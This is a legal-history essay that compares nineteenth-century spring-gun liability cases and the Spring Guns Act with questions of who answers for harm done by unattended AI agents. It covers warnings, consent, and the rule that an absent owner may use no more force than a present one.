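# Who answers for harm done by AI agents while their deployers are absent

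## Spring guns, AI agents and what it means to be absent

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire when a person trips a wire or opens a door. English landowners set them against poachers in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and American property owners later set them against burglars. The owner was usually somewhere else when the gun went off, so courts and legislatures had to decide who was responsible for the harm. Their rules on warnings, force, intent, trespassers and care are some of the oldest law on harm done by a device left to act alone. AI systems that keep working while their owners sleep are a new test of those rules.

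Outdoors, a gamekeeper mounted the gun on a swivel and ran a wire from it across a path. Anyone who walked into the wire pulled the barrel round and fired the gun. Warren (2025), in *Violence in the system*, a history written for the Museum of Cornish Life, explains that these guns fired into the victim's legs, but somebody altered the museum's example to shoot higher, which made it deadly. Indoors, the gun pointed at a door, and members of the household who knew about it used another door.

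Landowners wanted spring guns because they protected game cheaply. Shooting pheasants had become a mark of status by the late eighteenth century, just as enclosure (the conversion of common land into private property) was cutting villagers off from legal sources of food, and hungry people poached. A gun in the wood replaced a man on patrol. When Parliament debated a ban, Warren records, the MP Sir Richard Hussey Vivian objected that landowners would have to employ "a great additional force of gamekeepers".

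A spring gun fired no matter who touched its wire. Man-traps, the steel-jawed devices that landowners used alongside spring guns, caught children and other innocent people, and North Herts Museum's *Man traps and spring guns at Burymead* adds that landowners and their own staff were sometimes the victims. The London Review of Books' *Rural Reflections* quotes the clergyman Sydney Smith, who wrote of a land filled with "lurking engines of death". It treats this as an exaggeration and puts more emphasis on the "wanton, vicarious nature of the slaughter". Parliament banned both devices in 1827, except inside houses at night.

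### The law in outline

Most of the law at issue is tort law, which lets a person claim compensation from someone who has wrongfully harmed them, whether or not the two had a contract. The most common tort is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care when you owe them a duty of care. Suppose a farmer leaves a loaded shotgun leaning on a stile beside a footpath, and a walker knocks it over and is shot in the foot. To win a negligence claim, she has to prove that the farmer owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law recognises.

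Much of this depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm to that class of people. Harm to walkers on a footpath, for example, is easy to foresee. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents and liability, calls foreseeability a critical part of deciding a negligence claim, because a duty to guard against a harm is likely to arise where a reasonable person in the same position could have foreseen it.

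If the farmer ties the trigger to the stile because he wants to hit whoever climbs it, shooting a walker is battery, the tort of intentionally causing harmful or offensive contact with another person. The walker no longer has to prove carelessness, and she could win even if the contact did her no lasting damage. The farmer escapes liability only if he has a privilege, which is a legal justification, such as self-defence, that makes otherwise wrongful force lawful. Privileges have limits, and much spring-gun litigation is about whether the owner exceeded them.

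A defendant can be liable without being at fault. Under strict liability, a person pays for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer does for an employee.

All of this is civil law. The injured person sues, must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and usually wants money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can imprison. The same shooting can lead to both kinds of case. *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the best-known American spring-gun case, was a civil suit, while the English Act of 1827 made setting a spring gun a crime.

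### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent with access to the traveller's inbox and payment card can also compare fares, fill in the airline's forms and book a seat. Unlike with older automation, nobody writes out the agent's steps beforehand. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares traditional software to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. He contrasts this with AI systems whose behaviour neither developers nor deployers have wholly determined in advance.

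The developer is the organisation that trained or built the model or agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, whether or not it built the underlying model. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions or deals with it day to day. If a shop uses an AI company's model to run an agent that handles refunds on its website, the AI company is the developer, the shop is the deployer and the customer is the user. A subscriber who gives a task to a personal AI assistant is both deployer and user.

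Personal assistants of that sort reached ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September, at first for individuals on its $100-a-month ChatGPT plan and some business customers, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A subscriber might ask a Dot to check apartment listings against a budget, or to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal when the price goes up. Muse, a rival agent from Meta, does some of the same jobs for free.

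Programmers began using agents earlier. Anthropic, which develops a coding agent called Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A person is at the keyboard for much of that time. But the company's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* shows that the agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Experienced users were also more likely to approve the agent's actions automatically.

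An agent runs unattended when no human is positioned to see and stop an action before it takes effect. The word fits particular actions better than whole products, because the same agent could make an attended purchase and send an unattended email. A Dot, one of OpenAI's AI agents, cannot buy anything until its user reviews the items and the total, then passes a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Steele adds that the goal is for agents to have more control eventually. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a Dot may do on its own. If they have let it send messages, the safeguards between draft and recipient are automatic. Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a check called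 auto-review, which actions that could touch accounts or share information must pass, and a monitoring system that can pause or stop the agent.

Other arrangements leave more to the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of how engineers build these systems, describes two common alternatives to approval in advance. In one, a person inspects the results after the agent has acted, and in the other, the agent runs freely until a risk signal halts it. Inspection afterwards comes too late to stop an email that has already been sent, and a risk signal brings a person back only if it fires.

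Someone who clicks through two hundred approvals in a morning can give each one little attention, and so is close to absent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where sign-offs are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its configuration indicates. It proposes looking at how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch a materially wrong one planted as a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends putting human decisions at points chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the agent's next action.

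### Four kinds of absence

"The owner was away" can mean that the owner was far from the place where the harm happened, that time passed between the owner's last act and the harm, that the owner did not know what was happening at the time, or that the owner could not stop it.

Distance, knowledge and power do not always go together. A landowner at his window who sees a child running towards the spring gun's wire is close by and knows of the danger, but can only shout. A landowner who walks into his own wire in the dark is right beside it, but this does not protect him because he does not know where he is.

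| | Distance | Delay | Knowledge at the time | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring gun | A few yards to many miles | Hours to months | None of who is at the wire | None, short of going back to disarm it |
| Guard dog loose in a yard at night | Usually small | Hours | Some, from the barking | Some, if the handler is within earshot |
| Remotely piloted drone | Often thousands of miles | Seconds | Live video, with its blind spots | Nearly full until the weapon leaves the aircraft |
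| Overnight coding agent | None from the laptop, any distance from the machines it reaches | Minutes to hours | None while the deployer sleeps, perhaps a log in the morning | Real, but useless to someone asleep |

Distance matters less to blame than delay. A drone pilot may be on another continent, but still watches the target and decides when to fire, and for most purposes of blame this is equivalent to being there. Someone who sets a spring gun or starts an AI agent decides based on the facts at the time, which may change before it acts. The person at the door may be a doctor, and the old folder that the agent was told to clear out may be one a colleague has since started using.

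Whether a deployer is absent depends mostly on knowledge and power, and neither counts for much without the other. A device is attended only if someone can both see what it does and stop it. A deployer asleep beside a laptop could close the lid at any moment but doesn't know there is a reason to. The man at the window also fails this test, because he can see what the device does but can't stop it.

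An owner can also make up for absence beforehand by limiting what the device can do. *GenericAgent* (2026), which presents an agent of that name, describes an overnight session that began because the system detected that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task. It chose work from built-in routines, under a policy that allowed inspection, reporting, making tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, and excluded payments, outside publication and destructive changes. The user was absent by every measure that matters, but the worst likely outcome was small, as it is with an alarm gun, which fires a blank.

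Riley reports that users can open a Dot's cloud computer at any time and see what it is doing, whereas a landowner with a spring gun had to go and stand near the wire to know what was happening there. A user who could have checked from a phone but didn't therefore has a weaker excuse for not knowing.

### How far the likeness goes

The main similarity between spring guns and AI agents is that a person sets them going, leaves, and is not there to exercise judgment when it would have prevented the harm. The motive is often similar too, since both save labour, but beyond that the two differ.

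| | Spring gun | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Someone sets it and leaves | Someone gives it a goal and leaves |
| What it saves | Gamekeepers' wages | Staff time, or the user's own |
| What it is for | Wounding people, or frightening them off | Some useful task, with harm as a by-product |
| What it does | Fires one charge in one place | Takes steps that nobody fixed in advance |
| Who is at risk | Whoever comes to the wire | Anyone its accounts and tools can reach |
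| Typical harm | Death or bodily injury | Lost money, data or privacy; injury if it controls machinery |
| The maker's part | Ends when the gun is sold | May continue, if the developer also runs and monitors the agent |
| Tracing it afterwards | The gun is on the owner's land | Depends on logs, and on knowing that an agent was involved |

The landowner who set a spring gun knew what it would do, but not whom it would shoot or when. Someone who deploys an AI agent may not know what it will do either, and writers on liability disagree about how much that matters. Interface's brief raises the concern that harms from agents may often be unforeseeable, and so not obviously avoidable by taking more care. Herbosch thinks that scholars exaggerate the novelty. He argues that courts already handle uncertain causes in medical negligence, where it can be hard to tell whether a treatment changed the patient's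 recovery, and he wants to adjust existing tort law instead of creating a new regime. Part of the disagreement depends on how specifically the harm is described. Hardly anyone could predict the exact sequence of clicks by which an agent deletes the wrong files, but it is easy to foresee that it might delete some.

Who approaches whom may matter just as much. A spring gun endangers only people who come to it, which is why much of the old law concerns fences, notices and the rights of trespassers. An AI agent writes to strangers, places orders with them and changes records on their computers, though they may have done nothing to invite it.

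Spring guns and AI agents also differ in purpose. The spring gun's only function was to hurt people or threaten them with harm, whereas almost nobody who asks an agent to find a cheaper internet contract wants anyone hurt. Autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, combine features of both because their users intend harm, as the landowner did, but do not choose each target.

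The spring-gun cases raise questions that also apply to AI agents. Does a warning shift the risk to a person who goes ahead despite it? May an owner do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person, and does the answer change if the device can distinguish a burglar from a child? Who is treated as having done the harm, and what must that person have intended? What does an owner owe to people who had no right to be there, and how much should a deployer foresee before leaving an agent unattended? How should a developer, a deployer and a user share liability when each contributed to the harm? For some activities, even great care may be no defence. Armies face a similar problem with mines and booby-traps, but under different rules from those for spring guns on private land.

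## Whether a warning shifts the risk to the person harmed

Before Parliament intervened, an English landowner whose spring gun had shot someone had one good defence to a claim for damages, that the victim had known about the gun. The courts worked out the limits of this defence in three cases between 1817 and 1828.

### The English cases

In the first case, *Deane v Clayton* (1817), a landowner had hidden dog spears in his wood, spikes set at a height that let a hare run underneath but caught a dog chasing it. The plaintiff's dog ran onto one. The judges of the Court of Common Pleas split evenly over whether the landowner should pay. One view was that an owner must respect other people's rights but need not protect them from the consequences of their own wrongs. The other was that setting the spears was no different from spearing the dog by hand. Lord Suffield, who brought a bill against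 spring guns into the House of Lords in 1825, preferred the second view. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the Lords of a dog-spears case in which the dog's owner had won damages. If he meant *Deane v Clayton*, he was mistaken, because the judges had split evenly.

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood to gather nuts despite clear warning that there were spring guns in it. He set one off and sued. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person who willingly accepts a risk cannot complain of the harm that follows.

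Mr Justice Holroyd gave a further reason: a trespasser who knows about the guns and walks in anyway fires the gun by his own act. He therefore concluded that the nut-gatherer "was not an instrument, but an actor". A trespasser who treads on a hidden wire in ignorance, by contrast, is only the means by which the owner's earlier act takes effect. The MP Charles Tennyson read Holroyd's reasoning to the Commons five years later, and Hansard gives the passage at length.

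The judges differed on how far a warning protected the owner. Chief Justice Abbott expressly left open what would happen if the victim had not known about the spring guns. Mr Justice Best thought it lawful to set them in an enclosed field away from any road, provided that the owner's notices made it highly probable that everyone in the neighbourhood knew. This was looser than the test used by Abbott and Holroyd, who cared whether the warning had reached the man who was suing. Under Best's test, a stranger passing through might lose his claim without ever having heard of the guns.

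In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the victim had no warning. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house, and a thief had taken flowers and roots worth more than £20. Holbrook set a spring gun in the garden, with wires running across the paths about fifteen inches off the ground. He put up no notice and, hoping to catch the thief, asked an acquaintance to keep quiet about the gun. Bird, who was nineteen, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students.

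Bird won. The wires were visible from the garden wall, but Holbrook admitted that Bird had not seen them. At common law, an injured trespasser's claim depended on whether he had notice, and Bird had none. Mr Justice Burrough added, however, that no man may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly. Best, by now Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, also found for Bird. This was consistent with his earlier position, because even his looser test required the owner to warn people, and Holbrook had deliberately kept his gun secret.

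### When knowledge amounts to consent

Knowing about a danger is only part of agreeing to it. The nut-gatherer knew there were guns in the wood, understood what a gun could do to him, and would have lost only a few nuts by staying out. Since he went in anyway, it was fair to treat him as having chosen the risk.

That reasoning fails if any part of it is missing. A small child may be able to read the word "guns" and still not grasp that a wire in the grass will fire one. A person who cannot read learns nothing from a board. Someone running from an attacker may understand the board but has no real choice if the wood is the only way out. When Tennyson moved the second reading of Suffield's bill in the Commons, he mentioned people who could not read, people escaping attack, and officers with every right to be on the land in pursuit of a felon.

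The warning boards were not much good either. Nobody could read them at night, and a person might climb the fence between two of them. Suffield had heard from a man whose hat nearly blew off as he rode through a snowstorm. As he reached up to save it, he noticed a board warning of spring guns and man-traps in the wood beside the road. If the hat had blown into the wood, he would have had to abandon it or risk being shot.

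Some landowners put up boards warning of guns but set none. Sir John Shelley, who opposed a ban, told the Commons in 1827 that he did this himself. Such bluffs made honest warnings less useful, because a walker who ignored a board might not have believed it. Suffield had seen one board that added "N. B. This is no joke" to convince readers.

Even people who knew about the guns could forget them. Charles Barclay, an MP who set spring guns himself, told the same debate that his under-keeper had run into a wire while chasing a woodcock. The man heard the bang, fell over and lay still, expecting to die. He was unhurt, because Barclay had privately told his head keeper to take out the shot. The under-keeper had watched someone load the guns, which was better notice than any warning board could have given him, but he forgot about them while he was chasing the bird.

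Warnings therefore tended to protect the wrong people, because locals, including poachers, soon learned which woods had guns and strangers did not. Barclay could not remember a spring gun ever wounding a poacher, although poachers often came to woods that had them. Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, believed that most victims were wholly innocent or the keepers who had set the guns. These are politicians' impressions, and nobody in the debate produced a count. But Barclay used the guns, and Peel feared that banning them would increase crime, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

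Lord Ellenborough made the best case for notice in the Lords. He argued that if the owner gave a proper warning, the law held the thief who invaded the property responsible for the injury, not the person who set the gun. This is Holroyd's reasoning, and it is hard to fault for a thief who has read the board, but its appeal to consent does not justify injuring an innocent man. According to Hansard's *Spring Guns Bill*, Ellenborough maintained in the same speech that the guns were meant to deter theft, and that hitting an innocent man achieved this as completely as hitting a guilty one.

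Tennyson accepted that the court had decided *Ilott v Wilkes* correctly, but thought the decision irrelevant to whether spring guns should be legal. A gentleman who announced in the county newspaper that he would shoot any poacher he found in his woods, and then did so, would hang for murder despite the announcement. A victim's consent can defeat a private claim for compensation because that claim belongs to the victim, but the victim cannot waive a crime, which is a wrong against the public.

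### What Parliament did

The bill of 1825 passed its second reading in the Commons by 35 votes to 27 but never became law. In 1827 its supporters tried again, at first proposing to ban the guns only in woods and plantations, where most of the accidents happened. The Lords extended the ban to all land, then debated whether to exempt houses. Lord Lansdowne wanted to exempt the inside of a house, partly because the law already allowed a householder to resist a violent break-in, and partly because the father of a family could be expected to tell everyone where the guns were. Suffield objected that people walk in their sleep. According to Hansard, the exemption passed by 39 votes to 17, while an attempt to add hot-houses and other buildings failed by two votes.

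The Commons then had to choose between a ban and a warning. Charles Calvert, speaking for market gardeners near London, proposed allowing spring guns in gardens, hot-houses and conservatories that had a seven-foot wall and a conspicuous notice on it. This would have met most of the objections to boards in a wood, since people don't climb a seven-foot wall by accident. Lord Milton replied that people who could afford such places could also afford a watchman. According to Hansard, MPs rejected the amendment by 40 votes to 23. They accepted another of Calvert's proposals, which limited the exception for houses to the hours between sunset and sunrise.

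The Spring Guns Act 1827 changed the law by banning spring guns. Only weeks earlier, the Lord Chancellor had told the Lords that he believed they were legal if the owner gave due notice. Parliament re-enacted the ban as section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which is still in force. It is a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or other "engine" likely to kill or seriously injure, if the person setting it intends it to do so to a trespasser or anyone else who comes into contact with it, or sets it in such a way that it may. Someone who takes over land and knowingly leaves a previous occupier's gun in place commits the same offence. The section exempts ordinary vermin traps and devices set inside a dwelling-house at night to protect it, but it does not exempt an owner who puts up a notice.

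Prosecutors still use the section, though rarely. In *Cockburn, R v* (2008), the defendant had hung a steel plate with about twenty nails, each four inches long, inside his shed so that it swung down when someone opened the door. An army officer who was lawfully searching the property pushed the door open with his arm across his face, and a nail punctured his forearm. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. A warning sign on the shed door would have made no difference to the offence.

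In 1820 a warning was enough to defeat a claim, but by the end of 1827 it did not protect the owner from prosecution. It probably lost much of its value in civil cases too. Suffield withdrew a clause about the victim's right to sue because he thought it unnecessary. He told the Lords that once setting the gun was a crime, a civil action followed as a matter of course. Knowing about the gun still mattered somewhat inside the house at night, where everyone who belonged there could learn about it and a stranger was probably a burglar. Outside, too many of the people at risk had no chance to find out about it.

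### Users who agreed and strangers who did not

Section 31 will rarely apply to an AI agent, because the Court of Appeal treats an "engine" as a mechanical contrivance and most agents cause harm through messages and transactions. But deployers now put warnings on AI much as landowners put warning boards on trees, and the effect of a warning still depends on who has seen it.

A subscriber to an AI assistant is in a similar position to the nut-gatherer. She has accepted terms that warn of errors, gets some benefit from the assistant, and can stop using it whenever she likes. If it books the wrong hotel, the provider can fairly point to the warning. That defence is weaker if the warning was in the middle of a long document she accepted without reading, because her click shows that she wanted the service but gives little evidence of what she knew.

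English law limits the effect of such terms in any case. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a consumer does not accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a term that excludes a business's liability for negligence. No term or notice can exclude the business's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

A warning sign at the edge of a wood or around a minefield is useful because people who see it can go another way. But a stranger whom an AI agent writes about, or whose account it changes by mistake, has usually seen no warning and could have done nothing to avoid the harm if she had.

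Courts have begun to deal with both kinds of victim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024, the victim was a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada later refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the website, which the chatbot had linked to.

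The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part more than another. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer on the chatbot would have changed the result. But it does show that a customer does not accept the risk of a wrong answer just because the deployer has published the correct information elsewhere.

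### Google and the users who could have checked

The Munich Regional Court considered the position of strangers in LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May. Google shows some searchers an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, along with the usual links. Two related publishing companies in Munich complained about the overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for a scam, a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices. It also connected the publishers with unrelated companies, though none of the web pages it cited did so.

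German law normally treats a search engine as only indirectly responsible for what it finds, so the operator need not act until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is different because it contains new statements in its own words. Google was therefore directly responsible, and the publishers did not have to prove fault. They sought an injunction, a court order to stop, and got one covering most of the statements.

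Google argued in its defence that users could follow the links and check for themselves, and that they knew not to blindly trust information from AI. The court was willing to assume this was true. But a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused because readers could discover the error through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose headlines can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects them, because some people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

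Even a careful user who checked the linked sources would often have been unable to tell whether an AI Overview was true. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews it tested were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

A more basic problem with the defence is that the publishers had not relied on the overview. The defence might be reasonable against a user who believed an overview and lost money, but the publishers were losing their reputation with readers they had never met and could not make click on a link. The court observed that the publishers also could not sue the websites the overview cited, because those websites had never made the accusation.

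The ruling leaves some room for warnings. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points out that the overviews carried no visible warning that they might be unreliable, and a company might hope to win the next case by adding one. Disclosing that AI was involved is unlikely to be enough, since the overviews were already labelled as AI summaries. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Vetrugno reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned along similar lines under other branches of German law, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

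### An email with a footer

Suppose a lettings agency in Leeds leaves an AI agent running overnight to recommend tradesmen to landlords. The agent confuses a roofer with a firm that has a similar name, and emails forty landlords to say that he takes deposits and disappears. Each email ends with the line "AI may make mistakes". By lunchtime three landlords have cancelled jobs with him, and he sues the agency for libel, which is defamation in writing. Under English law, he must show that the emails have caused or are likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. He does not have to show that the agency was careless or meant to harm him.

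The footer is not evidence that the roofer consented, because he never received the email. He is in a stronger position than Bird, because Bird was trespassing when the gun went off.

The agency would do better to argue that the footer changes what the email means, since a court reads a message as a whole. A specific warning might do that. If the agent had written "we have found a complaint against a firm with a similar name and do not know whether it is the same one", a sensible landlord would have understood that the question was open. But "AI may make mistakes" leaves the accusation as it was, just as someone who says "I may be wrong, but he's a thief" has still called the man a thief. And if the same footer appears under every email the agency sends, even those confirming appointments, landlords will have stopped noticing it.

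The Munich court's reasoning supports the same conclusion, although it would not bind an English judge. Unlike Google's overviews, the emails did carry a hint of unreliability, in the footer. But the agency sent them because it wanted landlords to act on them, so it can hardly argue that no sensible landlord would. At most, the footer might reduce the damages if some landlords gave evidence that they had read it and disbelieved the story.

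The footer would help the agency more against a landlord than against the roofer. If one of the forty landlords dropped the roofer, hired someone worse and then blamed the agency for bad advice, the agency could reply that the landlord had received the warning and could have telephoned the roofer before cancelling. In the United States the footer could even help the roofer, who would generally have to prove that the agency was at least negligent. The footer is evidence that the agency expected its agent to make mistakes and still let it write to forty people about him.

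The person harmed can also warn the deployer. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February, first by email and then, when Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address, through its online form. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. The court thought an operator's duty to check a particular statement might arguably begin only when someone complains, but this did not help Google, which had not compared the overview with its sources even after the complaint. If the roofer phones the agency in the morning and the agent sends ten more emails about him that afternoon, a warning in the footer will do little to protect the agency.

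## Why an absent owner may use no more force than a present one

Mr Justice Burrough's maxim in *Bird v Holbrook*, that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly", does not depend on what the victim knew. If Holbrook had been in his garden, he could not lawfully have shot Bird or, according to Burrough, even detained him. Setting a gun triggered by a wire was another way of shooting him, so Holbrook had no right to do that either.

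Under the present-owner rule, a device may use no more force than its owner could lawfully use in person. Courts have applied two versions of this rule. The equivalence version treats an absent owner whose device shoots someone as if he had fired the gun himself. This can excuse him or make him liable, because the law allows an owner to shoot an intruder only in some situations. The strict version forbids devices that are likely to kill or seriously injure, even against an intruder whom the owner could lawfully have shot.

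### The thief in the goose-house

William Gilliam was tried for murder in the nineteenth century in the Criminal Court of the District of Columbia (*United States v. Gilliam*). He had set a spring gun in his goose-house, and it killed a man named Payne who was trying to get in at night. The judge said that someone who sets a gun without notice is responsible "as if he were present himself and fired the weapon". Gilliam escaped conviction because he was judged by what he could lawfully have done in person.

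He could have killed to stop a violent felony such as murder, robbery, rape, arson or burglary, because these crimes endanger life, or the law presumes that they do. He could not have killed a thief who quietly took goods from a field or an outlying shed. The judge pointed out that a man may not kill over an insult or even a humiliating assault, so a right to kill over stolen goods would protect property better than people.

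Burglary at common law meant breaking into a dwelling at night to commit a felony. Payne was after geese in an outbuilding, but the defence argued that a dwelling included the outbuildings inside the same enclosure. The goose-house stood between 35 and 60 feet from the house where Gilliam's family slept, and a single fence enclosed both. The judge told the jury that if the goose-house belonged to the dwelling in this way, and Payne had broken in to steal geese, he was a burglar and they must acquit Gilliam, which they did.

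Gilliam was acquitted because the position of a fence made the break-in count as burglary. The report of the case mentions no threat to anyone in the house, but the law presumed one from the burglary.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later adopted equivalence in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of American tort law that is not binding but that courts often follow. In the second edition, section 84 covers devices unlikely to cause death or serious injury, and section 85 covers those likely to. Under section 85, the owner is not liable if the intruder was in fact someone the owner, if present, could lawfully have killed or maimed.

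### The shotgun in the farmhouse

The Supreme Court of Iowa applied the rule to an empty building in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney inherited a farmhouse in 1957, and nobody lived there afterwards. Over the next ten years, intruders broke windows, took household items and made a mess. She and her husband Edward, who lived several miles away, boarded up the doors and windows and put up "no trespass" signs, the nearest 35 feet from the house. The break-ins continued, most recently on 8 June 1967.

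Three days later, the Brineys set a trap in the north bedroom. Edward cleaned and oiled his 20-gauge shotgun, and the couple fixed it to an iron bed with the barrel pointing at the door. A wire ran from the doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They nailed tin over the bedroom window. The gun could not be seen from outside, and they posted no warning. Edward testified that he had been "mad and tired of being tormented" but had not intended to injure anyone, and he did not explain why he had used a loaded shell.

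Marvin Katko had noticed the house while hunting and thought it was abandoned. He and a friend, Marvin McDonough, had already taken some old bottles and fruit jars from it for their collection of antiques. At about 9.30 p.m. on 16 July they came back for more, removed a board from a porch window and climbed in. When Katko started to open the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the shinbone.

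McDonough helped him out of the house. Katko spent 40 days in hospital, about a year in a cast and another year in a brace, and his leg remained deformed and shorter than before. He pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20. He received a $50 fine and a 60-day jail sentence, which he did not have to serve if he behaved well. He then sued the Brineys.

A jury of local residents decided the case at the Brineys' request. The trial judge told the jurors that Katko had committed a felony by breaking in, but not a felony of violence. An owner could use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that would kill or cause great bodily injury, even if the trespasser was breaking the law. A spring gun was justified only against someone who was endangering human life, or whose felony was violent or carried the death penalty.

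Katko had to prove four things:

1. The Brineys had set the gun in a vacant house to protect household goods from trespassers and thieves, and only they knew about it.
2. They had used more force than was reasonably necessary and than the law allows in defence of property.
3. He had suffered injury and loss, and how much.
4. The gun had directly caused them.

The jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. His medical bills and lost wages came to less than $3,600, so most of the $20,000 must have been for pain and lasting disability.

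On appeal, the Brineys argued that the law let them use a spring gun in a dwelling or warehouse to keep out a burglar or thief. The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected this argument and upheld the jury instructions. The majority relied in part on *Hooker v. Miller*, an 1873 Iowa case in which a vineyard owner had to pay a man who was shot while coming to steal grapes. It did not decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys had not challenged them at trial. Justice Larson alone dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have considered whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone.

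The court stressed that the case did not concern a man's right to protect his home and family, and it upheld instructions that allowed a spring gun against someone who endangered life. *Katko* therefore belongs with the equivalence cases. If Edward Briney had been in the room with the shotgun, he could have told Katko to get out, but he could not lawfully have shot him in the leg to protect a fruit jar.

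The result was unpopular. According to CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter in a torts casebook, the Brineys had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay the damages. Politicians in various states introduced "Briney Bills" to strengthen the right of self-defence. Some failed, and a court struck down at least one that passed.

### The pistol in the garage

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California went further in the criminal case of *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage. He kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage and sometimes slept there. Somebody stole tools from his home in March 1970. On 12 May he found the garage lock bent and pry marks on one of the doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors and wired it to fire when one opened a few inches.

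Two boys, Stephen, 16, and Robert, 15, had damaged the lock. They returned on the afternoon of 15 May, while Ceballos was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. They looked through the windows and saw nobody, so Stephen took off the lock with a crowbar. As he pulled the door open, a bullet from the pistol hit him in the face. He testified that he owed a friend money and had thought of selling some of Ceballos's musical equipment to pay it back, but had not definitely decided to steal anything.

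A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he got probation. On appeal he relied on *Gilliam*. He argued that Stephen was attempting a burglary and that an owner who was present could lawfully have shot him, so it was also lawful to set a pistol to fire in the owner's absence.

All seven judges disagreed and refused to apply the equivalence version in criminal law at all, partly because a trap gun endangers children, firemen and police officers as well as burglars. They said that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion", whereas an owner who is there may realise that he does not need to shoot.

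They also thought equivalence gave people no usable guidance, because guilt would depend on luck. Ceballos would have had a defence if a murderer had opened the garage door and threatened someone inside, but he had none because it was a boy with a crowbar who opened it. His actions on 13 May were the same in either case, and he could not have known that day whether he was committing a crime.

The Supreme Court of California added that Ceballos would have lost even if an absent owner could use the same force as a present one. Burglary in California had become much broader than the old common-law crime, and covered anyone who walked into a shop intending to steal. The judges observed that it would be absurd to let a store detective kill such a person. So a burglary justified deadly force only if it threatened death or serious injury, or reasonably seemed to. This one threatened nobody, because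 the boys were the only people there.

That last step settles an ambiguity in the words "if there in person". The court held that the phrase does not suppose the owner is really there. If it did, imagining Ceballos asleep in the garage would put a possible victim in front of the burglars, and a break-in that endangered nobody would be treated as one that might have endangered him. An owner could then justify a gun in any empty building. Ceballos said he was afraid of coming home one night to a desperate thief, but nobody was home when the pistol fired.

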